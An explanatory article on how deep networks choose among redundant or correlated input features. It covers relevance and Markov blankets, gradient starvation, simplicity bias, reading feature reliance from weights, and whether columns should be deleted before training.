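# How automatic feature selection in deep learning hides redundant inputs and makes models harder to explain

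## What features are and who chooses them

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the formula predicts known outcomes from a set of measurements, called features. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default might have a table with one row per past loan and a hundred columns, such as income, age, postcode and late payments. The bank's developers feed the whole table to a deep neural network, a model with many layers of simple calculations in which each layer works on the results of the one before. The trained network predicts well on loans that weren't used in its training. But if an auditor asks which of the hundred columns it needed, nobody can say, because training produces millions of adjusted numbers and no list of the columns needed. Sixty of the columns might be dispensable. Two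 might record the same fact under different names, and the network could depend on either one or on a mixture of both.

"Feature" has two meanings here. An input feature is a measured quantity that people give to a model, such as a column of a table, a pixel or a word. A learned feature is a quantity that the network computes from its inputs, inside its layers. In *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, Angelov and Soares (2019) passed photographs through an existing image network and read 4,096 learned features per picture from one late layer. No person decided what any of these numbers should measure, and they lack the name and source that a column of the bank's table has.

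### From a written list to none

Angelov and Soares recount that before deep learning, turning raw data into features took substantial subject expertise. Specialists in computer vision, for example, replaced an image's pixels with histograms of oriented gradients, which count how often edges run in each direction in each part of the image. The next step was feature selection, which means choosing the input features a model will use. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, recalled that as of 1997 few fields used more than 40 features. By 2003, a gene-expression dataset could have 6,000 to 60,000 features, too many to sort through by hand, and usually covered fewer than 100 patients.

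Automatic selection methods fall into three families. A filter scores the columns before any model is trained, for instance by their correlation with the outcome. A wrapper trains the model repeatedly on different sets of columns and keeps the set that gives the best predictions. Forward selection, for example, starts with no columns and adds the most helpful one at each step. An embedded method selects columns during training. CART, a procedure for growing decision trees, tests some columns at the branches and leaves the others out.

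Developers had good reason to select features carefully, because surplus columns made the models of the time less accurate. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, describe a program that grew a decision tree for an artificial problem in which three of the six columns had no bearing on the answer. The tree was wrong on 24.3% of cases, but the error fell to 11.1% when the program used only the three useful columns. Selection also made models easier to read. On a set of credit-card applications, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, used a wrapper to shrink a decision tree from 44 nodes to 16, and its accuracy rose slightly.

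Whichever method people used, they ended up with a list of features, and a reader can spot some mistakes in a list. Kohavi and John give the example of FOCUS, a filter that looks for the smallest set of columns sufficient to determine the outcome in the training data. Given medical records that include each patient's social security number, FOCUS would select only that number, because it identifies every patient. A model trained on it would be useless for new patients, but a doctor who saw the list would reject it at once.

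End-to-end learning means training one model from raw inputs to output, with no separate step in which people choose or design features, and so no list of chosen features. People still decide which hundred columns go into the table, but training determines everything after that. A deep network could be called an embedded method, like a decision tree, but a tree's branches show which columns it uses, whereas a trained network ordinarily gives some weight to every column. Angelov and Soares describe a network's parameters as "abstract and detached from the physical nature of the problem being modelled". They also grant that automatic extraction is very attractive where human expertise is scarce or expensive, which is a large part of why it replaced the older practice.

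*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews 259 papers on interactive visual tools for people who build or use models. It observes that neural networks now do most feature selection and construction. Only six of the papers dealt with improving the quality of features, and interest in the subject declined between 2016 and 2020. The count is at best a rough indicator of how far this work has shifted from people to networks, because visualization is only one research community among many.

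### Relevance and redundancy

Deciding whether a column is dispensable requires definitions that distinguish a duplicate column from an uninformative one. A table with four columns illustrates them. Column A records whether a borrower has lost their job (1 for yes, 0 for no). Column B is an exact copy of A under another name. Column C records whether the borrower has no savings, and column N is the result of a coin toss. A, C and N are independent of one another, and each equals 1 half the time. A borrower defaults (Y = 1) exactly when A and C both equal 1.

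John and colleagues argued that relevance comes in two degrees. Write X for the column in question and S for all the other columns together. X is strongly relevant if, for at least one combination of values that can occur,

P(Y | X, S) ≠ P(Y | S).

This means that learning X changes the probability of the outcome even for someone who already knows every other column. Column C passes this test because, for a borrower with A = B = 1, the probability of default is 1/2 when C is unknown and 1 when C = 1. Column A fails because anyone who knows B already knows A.

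X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but there is some smaller selection S′ from the other columns for which

P(Y | X, S′) ≠ P(Y | S′).

Column A meets this condition with S′ = {C}. If we know only that C = 1, the probability of default is 1/2, and learning that A = 1 raises it to 1. Column B is weakly relevant for the same reason. A column that meets neither condition is irrelevant. Column N is irrelevant because the coin toss it records adds no information, whichever other columns are known. Kohavi and John state the same distinctions in terms of a Bayes classifier, the best predictor available to someone who knew all the true probabilities. Removing a strongly relevant column makes that predictor worse, but removing an irrelevant one never does.

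A and B are both weakly relevant, but one of them has to stay. If a developer deletes either one and retrains the model, accuracy remains at 100%. If the developer deletes both, the best achievable accuracy is 75%, which is what the bank would get by predicting that nobody ever defaults. So testing the removal of one column at a time can make two columns look safe to delete when only one of them can be.

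Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, supplied the missing piece with a concept from probability theory, the Markov blanket. A set of columns M is a Markov blanket for X if, once M is known, X carries no further information about the outcome or about any other column. With R for the columns outside X and M, the condition is

P(Y, R | X, M) = P(Y, R | M)

for all combinations of values that can occur. B on its own is a blanket for A, and A is a blanket for B. C has none. The coin toss N has the empty set as its blanket, because it tells nobody anything to begin with. The criterion therefore catches irrelevant and redundant columns alike, which was the aim: Koller and Sahami wanted to eliminate any feature that adds little or nothing to what the remaining ones supply. They regarded the ideal version of their method as computationally intractable and offered an approximation.

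A redundant input is a relevant one that has a Markov blanket among the columns still in the table. Once A is removed, B has no blanket left and becomes strongly relevant. Whether a column is redundant therefore depends on the other columns, and can change whenever someone edits the table. In *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, Yu and Liu (2004) handled relevance and redundancy in separate stages of feature selection, arguing that finding the relevant features is not enough when there are hundreds or thousands of them.

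Developers routinely create something very close to exact copies. Kohavi and John point to the usual way of giving a neural network a category such as color. With four possible colors, the developer makes four columns, each 1 for its own color and 0 otherwise, so any three columns determine the fourth.

Highly correlated columns can still add information to each other, though people often mistake high correlation for redundancy. Guyon and Elisseeff construct two columns that measure the same difference between two groups, each with its own independent noise. The columns are correlated because both track the group. Neither is redundant, because averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of √2 and separates the groups better than either column can alone. In their analysis, only perfectly correlated columns are sure to add nothing to each other.

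### Use, need and association

The question "Which inputs matter?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion about deep networks comes from using evidence about one meaning to answer another.

A trained model uses an input if its output changes when that input changes and all the others stay fixed. The task needs the input if the best accuracy attainable with it is higher than the best attainable without it. Checking this requires training again, because the finished network alone doesn't show the best accuracy attainable without the input. An input X is associated with the outcome Y if P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y), a property of the data that doesn't depend on any model.

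The answers differ if the bank trains a network on the four columns and the network happens to depend on B and C, and slightly on N, whose coin tosses lined up with defaults by chance in the training rows.

| Column | Relevance | Does this network use it? | Does the task need it? | Is it associated with default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lost job) | weak | no | only if B is absent | yes |
| B (copy of A) | weak | yes | only if A is absent | yes |
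| C (no savings) | strong | yes | yes | yes |
| N (coin toss) | irrelevant | slightly | no | no |

An analyst who ranked the columns by correlation would report that A and B matter equally, which is true of the data but not of the network. If the supplier of column B stopped delivering it, the network would fail, even though the task can be done without B as long as A is available.

An input can also be necessary for prediction without being associated with the outcome on its own. Kohavi and John give an example with five columns of zeros and ones, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the first two columns differ. The fourth column is the reverse of the second, and the fifth is the reverse of the third. No single column changes the probability of the outcome from 1/2, so testing each one for association would discard all five. Yet the first column is strongly relevant, because without it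 the other four predict the outcome no better than chance. Suppressor variables are also unrelated to the outcome, but they improve prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

Whether an input is needed also depends on the kind of model. In another of Kohavi and John's examples, the outcome is 1 if the third column is 1 or if the first two both are. All three columns are strongly relevant. But a model that can only check whether every column on some list has a given value is most accurate when it uses the third column alone, at 87.5%, and adding any other column lowers its accuracy. Conversely, a column that always equals 1 carries no information, but a certain restricted linear classifier still needs it. It is therefore best to call an input superfluous for a particular kind of model if developers could remove it and retrain that kind of model without losing accuracy.

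Finding the smallest set of columns with the lowest attainable error, which Peña and Nilsson call the minimal-optimal problem, can take a lot of computation. A hundred columns form 2^100 possible subsets, about 10^30. Peña and Nilsson showed that, under mild assumptions, it is not necessary to try them all, and removing columns step by step can be enough. Even so, going from a hundred columns to none, with a new model for every candidate removal, takes 5,050 rounds of training. That takes an afternoon for a small decision tree but may be impractical for a large network.

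### The difficulty with learned features

The central claim about automatic feature selection is that it leaves redundancy in place, in a form that people cannot readily recognize. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the features deep networks extract perform better than handcrafted ones but are hard to interpret. Some of these learned features are redundant, and removing them would save storage and could help the model on new cases. But without a clear understanding of what the features mean, "it is hard to judge whether a feature is redundant". They proposed that researchers build visual tools that experts could use to find and remove redundant features.

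A program could detect redundancy without interpreting the features, because the definitions above don't refer to meaning. It could establish that B is redundant given A without knowing that either column has to do with jobs. Yuan and colleagues wrote only that the judgment is hard without interpretation, and there are two good reasons to agree with them.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. The blanket condition compares probabilities across every combination of values, and with 4,096 learned features almost no combination occurs twice. People can avoid this problem when they know what the features mean. Someone who knows that one column is annual salary and another is monthly salary can tell that one is redundant without estimating any probabilities.

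An example from the same survey illustrates the other, more fundamental reason. Yuan and colleagues describe a set of training photographs in which every dog is dark and every cat is light, to show that a network may come to emphasize color and ignore the shapes of faces and ears. The example also shows that redundancy can be an accident of the sample. Either color or shape is enough to tell the dogs from the cats in those photographs, so each makes the other redundant, and no statistical test on the same photographs would favor keeping one over the other. A model trained without shape, however, will classify a black cat as a dog. Only someone who knew that one feature measured color and the other shape could have predicted this error.

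The bank has the advantage of named columns, so its developers could recognize two salary columns as the same quantity. They would still have no record of which one their network had come to depend on.

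## How training chooses inputs without recording the choice

A model with two weights can show how training handles two salary columns. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the values in the columns and training adjusts the weights w1 and w2. Suppose that the outcome is y = x1 and that x2 carries the same information as x1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts in this example with both weights at zero. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

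### The same information in two columns

If x2 = x1, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·x1, which is right on every row whenever w1 + w2 = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights meet that condition. Gradient descent ends at w1 = w2 = 0.5 because the columns are identical, so the two weights get the same updates and grow together.

Now let x2 = 2·x1, as if the second column held the same amounts in a unit half the size. The prediction becomes (w1 + 2w2)·x1. Write E for half the mean squared error and s for the average of x1² over the rows. The slopes that drive the two weights are

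∂E/∂w1 = s(w1 + 2w2 − 1)

∂E/∂w2 = 2s(w1 + 2w2 − 1).

The second slope is always twice the first, so w2 stays at twice w1 throughout training. Putting w2 = 2w1 into w1 + 2w2 = 1 gives 5w1 = 1, so the weights end at 0.2 and 0.4. Column x1 contributes 0.2·x1 to the prediction, and column x2 contributes 0.4·2x1 = 0.8·x1. The copy provides 80% of the prediction only because of its units.

Both results are cases of the minimum-norm solution, the perfect solution whose weights lie closest to zero. If x2 = c·x1, the perfect solutions form the line w1 + c·w2 = 1. The point on that line nearest to zero lies in the direction (1, c), which is also the only direction in which gradient descent can move from zero. Solving for it gives

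w1 = 1/(1 + c²), w2 = c/(1 + c²),

so the second column supplies c²/(1 + c²) of the prediction. That is a half when c = 1 and four fifths when c = 2. For a monthly salary and an annual one, c = 12, and the annual column supplies 144/145 of the prediction, or 99.3%. Developers often rescale all columns to the same spread before training, which restores the even split.

Real networks start from small random weights instead of zeros, which adds a second arbitrary influence on the final weights. With x2 = x1, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If they start at 0.6 and −0.2, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Another run on the same table, with different starting weights, would end with a different split but exactly the same predictions, so any attribution computed from the weights would depend on the random start.

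Statisticians have a standard tool for forcing a cleaner choice, the L1 penalty. It adds a small multiple of |w1| + |w2| to the error, which tends to push some weights to exactly zero, so the model shows which columns it uses. When the penalty is very small, it picks a perfect solution with the lowest |w1| + |w2|. If x2 = x1, that total is 1 for every split without negative weights, including 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 and 0, so the penalty leaves the split undetermined. If x2 = 2·x1, the total is 1 using x1 alone, 0.6 with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.5 using x2 alone. The penalty therefore drops x1, which leaves a record of the choice, but the choice only reflects which column had the larger numbers.

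### Gradient starvation

The two weights grew at the same rate because both columns were equally easy to use. In a deep network, some patterns take much longer to learn than others, and the usual classification loss then weakens the training signal for the patterns learned later.

A network that sorts borrowers into two classes gives each borrower a score. The margin m is that score with its sign set so that it is negative for a mistake and large for a confident correct prediction. The logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), and this factor multiplies every weight adjustment that comes from the borrower's row. It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. Once one column has raised a borrower's margin from 0 to 4, that borrower's row has about one twenty-eighth of its original influence on the weights of every other column, including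 columns that could have classified the borrower correctly on their own.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analyzed a network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. Every example of one class contains a first pattern, a fraction λ of them also contain a second, and neither pattern occurs in the other class. Let α and β measure how far the network has learned the first and the second pattern, and let z be the positive weight that leads to the output. The second pattern then grows at the rate

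β′ = λz / (1 + e^(z(α + β))).

Because α is in the exponent of the denominator, learning the first pattern slows the learning of the second. Suppose training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about the class, and one example in ten has the second pattern. The network's confidence in an example that has only the second pattern is then at most 72%, although that pattern never occurs outside the class. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that examples of different classes activate different hidden units from the start.

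The same researchers then brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs and trained a standard deep network on them. It classified altered test pictures with 100% accuracy and unaltered ones with 43.2%, which is worse than guessing. They attributed this to frequency, since the brightness cue appears in every picture while whiskers and outlines vary. But brightness is also much easier to compute than an animal's shape, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

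In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) used a simpler case, in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In the first, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the second, a slight shift of the points opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network then separated them almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate, so its boundary ran very close to the data. Neither longer training nor a different architecture or optimizer restored the curved boundary. Adding weight decay, dropout or batch normalization, which are commonly used to help models perform well on new data, did not restore it either.

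They also gave starvation a formal definition. Write s_i for the strength of pattern i in the data and z_j* for the network's response to pattern j at the end of training. Pattern i starves pattern j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

so that strengthening i in the data weakens the response to j. For a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights, they proved that the stronger of two coupled patterns always starves the weaker.

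Their remedy, spectral decoupling, supports this explanation. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which limits the benefit of growing more confident about examples the network already classifies correctly. With that change, the network learned the curved boundary between the crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also tried it on colored handwritten digits, where color agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Random errors in the labels capped accuracy at 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test pictures, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned color, but it also learned the digits' shapes, which shows that the training pictures contained enough information to learn them. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the method with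 access to the test conditions, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

### Simplicity bias

Starvation explains why the pattern a network learns first can keep it from learning the others, but not which pattern it learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed that it learns the simplest pattern first, and built datasets in which "simple" has an exact meaning.

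Their main dataset has 50 coordinates. In the first, one class takes values from −1 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, and separating them takes a boundary with four linear pieces. The researchers measure complexity by the number of pieces. Any one coordinate is enough to determine the class, so the other 49 are redundant. Before training, the researchers randomly rotated the data so that no single input column contained the simple coordinate.

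A randomization test showed which coordinates a trained network used. The test replaced a coordinate's value in each test row with the value from a randomly chosen row, which breaks the coordinate's link to the class but preserves its overall distribution. Randomizing the simple coordinate lowered the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks one class above the other, from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance). The AUC stayed at 1.0 when all 49 complex coordinates were randomized together, and the distribution of raw scores didn't change either. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

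When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, so those were not too hard to learn. Having many complex coordinates didn't help, since a network with 2,000 hidden units, given one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones, produced the same pair of results, 0.5 and 1.0. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help either, because they all relied on the simple coordinate.

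A version with images joined a handwritten zero or one from MNIST to a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four image networks classified the pairs perfectly from the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not affect their accuracy. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when the photographs were its only input.

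In these experiments the neglected inputs were redundant, so ignoring them did not reduce accuracy on similar data. In a further experiment by Shah and colleagues, it did. They made the simple coordinate less reliable, so that it could predict only 95% of cases, while every complex coordinate still predicted all of them. The networks kept using the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data, although the same networks reached 100% when that coordinate was absent. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay made no difference. Irrelevant columns had reduced the accuracy of Kohavi and John's decision tree, but the input that reduced accuracy here was informative. A developer who saw only the 95% score would have no reason to suspect that removing an input could raise it.

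Mathematical results support the same conclusion, though for shallow networks. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple coordinate in a stylized version of their data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a broad family of datasets in which the columns are independent within each class. If a single threshold can separate the classes in exactly one column, then an extremely wide network trained to convergence depends on that column alone, however many others would also suffice. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) covers a task in which the true rule combines two inputs, neither of which helps alone, and a third input offers an unreliable shortcut. The paper proves that training prioritizes the shortcut by separately tracking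 the parts of each hidden unit's weights that point toward the true rule and toward the shortcut.

Morwani and colleagues also found a comparable pattern in photographs that weren't constructed to show it. They took 2,048 learned features from an existing image network and trained a small network on them to sort pictures into two classes. One direction in the feature space, a weighted sum of the features, almost determined the result by itself. When they kept a picture's value along that direction and took everything else from another picture, accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 89.9%. When they swapped only the value along that direction, accuracy fell to 49.5%. A second network, trained on the features with that direction removed, still classified the pictures well.

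### When complex features count

Later experiments qualify the claim that networks ignore complex features. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the digit-and-photograph task so that the digit ruled out some labels but left more than one possible. Each digit appeared in training with two of the four classes of photograph. The digit 1, for example, appeared only with cars and cats. Du then tested the network on every combination. It labeled 99.73% of the pictures with a 1 as a car or a cat, and it labeled 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. The digit gave no reason to choose "cat" over "car" for a dog, so the network must have used the photograph, the more complex input, but only to choose between the labels that the digit had left open.

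A network can also retain information about an input that its output barely uses. Du's network scored 49.2% on the mixed combinations. Retraining only its last layer, on data without the misleading pairing, raised the score to 68.1%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%. The earlier layers had evidently kept some information about the photographs that the output had not used, but less than a network trained without digits would have extracted. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applied a spectral analysis to networks trained on Shah and colleagues' original pairs of images. It treated the top-ranked components as the most important features and found that they generally reflected the photograph. This need not contradict the randomization test, which measures what changes the output and can't detect information that a network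 computes but doesn't use.

In a large vision model trained on ordinary photographs, simplicity bias looks more like a gradient than a switch. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 learned features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They scored the complexity of a feature z as

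K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(layer ℓ → z),

where the sum runs over the network's n layers and I measures how well a simple linear formula can recover z from layer ℓ. A feature that is available from the early layers onward gets a low score. Detectors for sky, grass and watermarks came out as simple, and detectors for whiskers and insect legs as complex. The importance of a feature was the average size of its contribution to the score for a class.

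By the end of training, more complex features tended to be less important. They also tended to emerge later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and the time it took to emerge. After the first of 90 passes through the training data, however, importance and complexity showed no such relation. Over the remaining passes, the most important features became simpler, in that earlier layers came to supply them. Fel and colleagues caution that their measure can overstate complexity early in training, when the layers are not yet well organized, so the first-pass finding is weaker than the others. They also studied only one model. Still, their results suggest that training keeps changing which features the model relies on long after those features first appear.

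### What the weights show

If training assigns more weight to some inputs than to others, it should be possible to read the choice from the weights. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for doing so, the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is a relation that researchers posit first and justify afterwards. Let W be the matrix of weights in a network's first layer, with one column per input, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output, the list of numbers saying how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The ansatz states that after training on n examples,

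WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal holds one number per input, the average squared sensitivity of the output to that input. The diagonal of WᵀW holds the sum of the squared weights attached to the same input. If the two sides match, the inputs with large first-layer weights are the ones that move the output. The same relation is supposed to hold in deeper layers, with the learned features that enter a layer in place of the inputs.

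Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data, much like the bank's. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. They set the initial first-layer weights close to zero so that what remained of those random values after training would not distort the comparison. The correlation was weaker in networks with larger initial weights.

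The method can reveal unexpected choices. One network judged from portraits whether a person was wearing lipstick, with 90.8% accuracy, but its first-layer weights were largest on the eyes. To check this, the researchers altered the test pictures. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points when they gave everyone the same lips and by 27.2 when they replaced the eyes. For other portrait tasks, they trained new networks on only the 2% of pixels with the largest diagonal values. Accuracy rose consistently, so the other 98% were unnecessary for that kind of network.

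They also saw a network change which inputs it relied on during training. They marked pictures of airplanes and trucks with a small star in one corner, white for one class and black for the other. The network soon classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, but scored about 80% on test pictures. As training continued, the weight on the star's pixels grew and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. Training accuracy could not reveal this change because it was already close to 100%.

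The weights show how much the model uses each input, though, not whether it needs that input. In the two-column model with x2 = 2·x1, the gradient on every row is (0.2, 0.4), and its outer product has 0.04 and 0.16 on the diagonal and 0.08 elsewhere. The diagonal correctly indicates that the model relies more on x2. But any linear model with weights 0.2 and 0.4 has the same matrix, even if its two columns are unrelated and both necessary, so the matrix can't show that one of the columns here is redundant.

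The formula also has limits. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved a version of it for linear networks with L layers, in which WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. They also constructed some nonlinear networks for which the relation fails even though the networks fit their training data arbitrarily well. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative derived from first principles. It covers any weight matrix that a network applies by multiplication, provided that training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero. A developer who infers a network's choice of inputs from its first-layer weights should therefore confirm it by changing the inputs, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with the portraits.

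### How the amount of data changes the choice

The experiments so far hold the training set fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the size of that set helps to determine which feature a network uses. They treat learning as the problem of sending someone the correct labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model and then corrects its errors. For a model p and N training examples, the expected length of the message, apart from a part that is the same for all models, is

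L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The description is paid for once, while the corrections grow with every example.

Suppose that a model based on a simple feature takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per example, and that a model based on a complex feature takes 1,000 bits and costs none. With 1,000 examples the simple model is cheaper, at 400 bits against 1,000. The totals meet at

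N = (1,000 − 100)/0.3 = 3,000,

and beyond that point the complex model is cheaper. If networks behave like efficient compressors, they should switch from one feature to the other at about that size.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether handwritten digits in small images were below 5. In one series of experiments, the digit's shape determined the label, while its color matched the label in only 75% of cases. Networks trained on few images relied on the color shortcut, and those trained on many relied on shape. In another series, random label errors limited shape to 85% accuracy. A strip of pixels at the edge showed which of two color codes applied to the image, but using this artifact meant memorizing 100 different patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate training set sizes and switched to the memorized patterns when the training set was largest.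 Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The match is close, but the description length of each model also came from experiments. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training the same kind of network on each feature separately and recording how many examples it needed, so "simple" here means "quick to learn". The result shows that learning curves for single features can be used to predict which feature a network will rely on when more than one is available. The networks had only two hidden layers. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, whereas the actual networks switched gradually and used a mix of features near the switching point.

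When a simple and a complex feature both predict perfectly, neither needs any corrections, so no amount of data will justify the longer description. This helps explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' main experiments ignored the complex coordinates entirely. With their blurred coordinate, by contrast, the account implies that the networks would eventually have switched if the training set had kept growing. Similarly, a bank that retrains the same network every year on a longer table could end up depending on different columns, even though nobody had changed the design. For exact copies in the same units, both terms of the formula are equal, so it gives no reason to expect one column over the other.

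Training can therefore spread weight over several copies of the same information or ignore all but one of them, and you can't tell which from the model's accuracy. When x2 = x1, weights on x1 and x2 of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0 and 1 all give perfect predictions, so the bank could not have told the three models apart by testing them on intact data. If the supplier of x2 started sending zeros, the first model's predictions would fall to half the correct value, the second's to nine tenths and the third's to zero.

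## The case for leaving the choice to the network

A developer can accept all of this and still give the network every column. On this view, a person who deletes columns in advance is guessing, and every wrong guess reduces accuracy. Training can weigh a hundred columns together against the known outcomes, which no person can do. If an auditor later asks which columns mattered, someone can study the finished model to find out. The best evidence for this position comes from images and speech, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones within a few years.

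### Learned features against designed ones

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate the problem in their review of deep learning with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can have very similar ones. Selecting the right pixels wouldn't help, because a pixel that falls on an ear in one picture may fall on grass in another. A person or a program has to build new features out of the pixels, and a deep network does so in stages. Its first layer typically detects edges, its second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers combine these into parts of objects and then whole objects.

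In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which used about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, deep networks almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods. In speech recognition, a deep network set a record on a standard small-vocabulary test in 2009, and by 2012 its successors were running on Android phones. LeCun and colleagues expected more such successes because deep learning needs little engineering by hand and so can easily take advantage of more data and faster computers. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, makes the same point. It calls researchers' attempts to build their own knowledge into their systems a colossal waste of time, and notes that computer vision has since discarded its hand-designed features.

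People still contributed a good deal to both successes. The 2009 speech network received coefficients that an earlier processing step had extracted from the sound wave. Image networks rely on convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in the picture, and this works because an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. The bank's table has no such regularity, because its age and postcode columns share no pattern that a single detector could use. Its columns also already have meanings, so a network has less to construct. The record in vision and speech is therefore weak evidence about tables.

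### What deletion throws away

For tabular data, a better argument is that columns that look redundant often aren't. In Guyon and Elisseeff's example from the first section, averaging two noisy columns separates two groups better than either column alone. Suppose two credit bureaus each score how stretched a borrower's finances are. Borrowers who repay average −1 on each score, and borrowers who default average +1. Each score also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent between the bureaus.

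If the bank has one column and half the borrowers default, its best rule is to predict default whenever the score is positive. That rule is wrong for 15.9% of borrowers. The average of the two columns has noise with variance

(1 + 1)/4 = 1/2,

so its standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The distance between the groups is still 2. Applied to the average, the same rule is wrong for only 7.9% of borrowers, so a developer who deleted one column as a near-duplicate would double the error rate. With four such columns, the error falls to 2.3%.

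The gain depends on how the errors are correlated. If they have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 1, the second bureau repeats the first one's mistakes and its column adds nothing. At ρ = −0.5, the mistakes partly cancel and two columns do as well as four independent ones. Some columns, called suppressor variables, can be useless alone but valuable in combination with others. Few developers know how the errors in their columns are related, which is a good reason not to delete columns just because they look redundant.

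Noise also removes some of the arbitrariness described in the previous section. With exact copies, every pair of weights that added up to 1 gave perfect predictions. When a linear model predicts the outcome, coded as −1 or +1, from the two noisy scores, only one pair of weights minimizes the mean squared error: 1/3 on each column. The error is then 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the best model that uses a single column. Training will find these weights without anyone having to choose between the inputs.

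Caruana and de Sa (2003), in *Benefitting from the Variables that Variable Selection Discards*, found a use even for columns that do harm as inputs. They trained the network to predict some of the discarded columns, as well as the outcome, from the remaining columns. These extra targets are needed only during training. An artificial problem in their earlier paper, *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, shows why this can help. The network received two numbers, A and B, each as a ten-digit binary code, and had to learn a function of A + B from 50 examples. Another column held the same function of A − B, which is almost uncorrelated with the target.

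Adding this column as an extra input made no significant difference, with an average error of 0.0647 against 0.0648 without it. Using it as an extra target instead reduced the error to 0.0631. Both functions require the network to decode A and B first, so learning to predict the second improved the decoding for the first.

The method also worked on real data. In *Using Feature Selection to Find Inputs that Work Better as Extra Outputs*, Caruana and de Sa trained networks to recognize the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Each case was 60 DNA letters, coded as 180 binary columns. They ranked the columns with Koller and Sahami's approximate Markov blanket method and compared four arrangements.

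| Columns used as inputs | Columns used as extra targets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 180 | none | 90.98% |
| best 30 | none | 94.16% |
| best 60 | none | 93.66% |
| best 30 | next 30 | 94.32% |

Turning 30 of the discarded columns into targets raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, so they did contain something useful, which seems to support keeping everything. But deleting 150 columns had already raised accuracy by 3.18 points, which is evidence that a network given every column can do worse. The networks were small by current standards and had only 667 training cases, so this result may not hold for later ones.

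### Plain networks and useless columns

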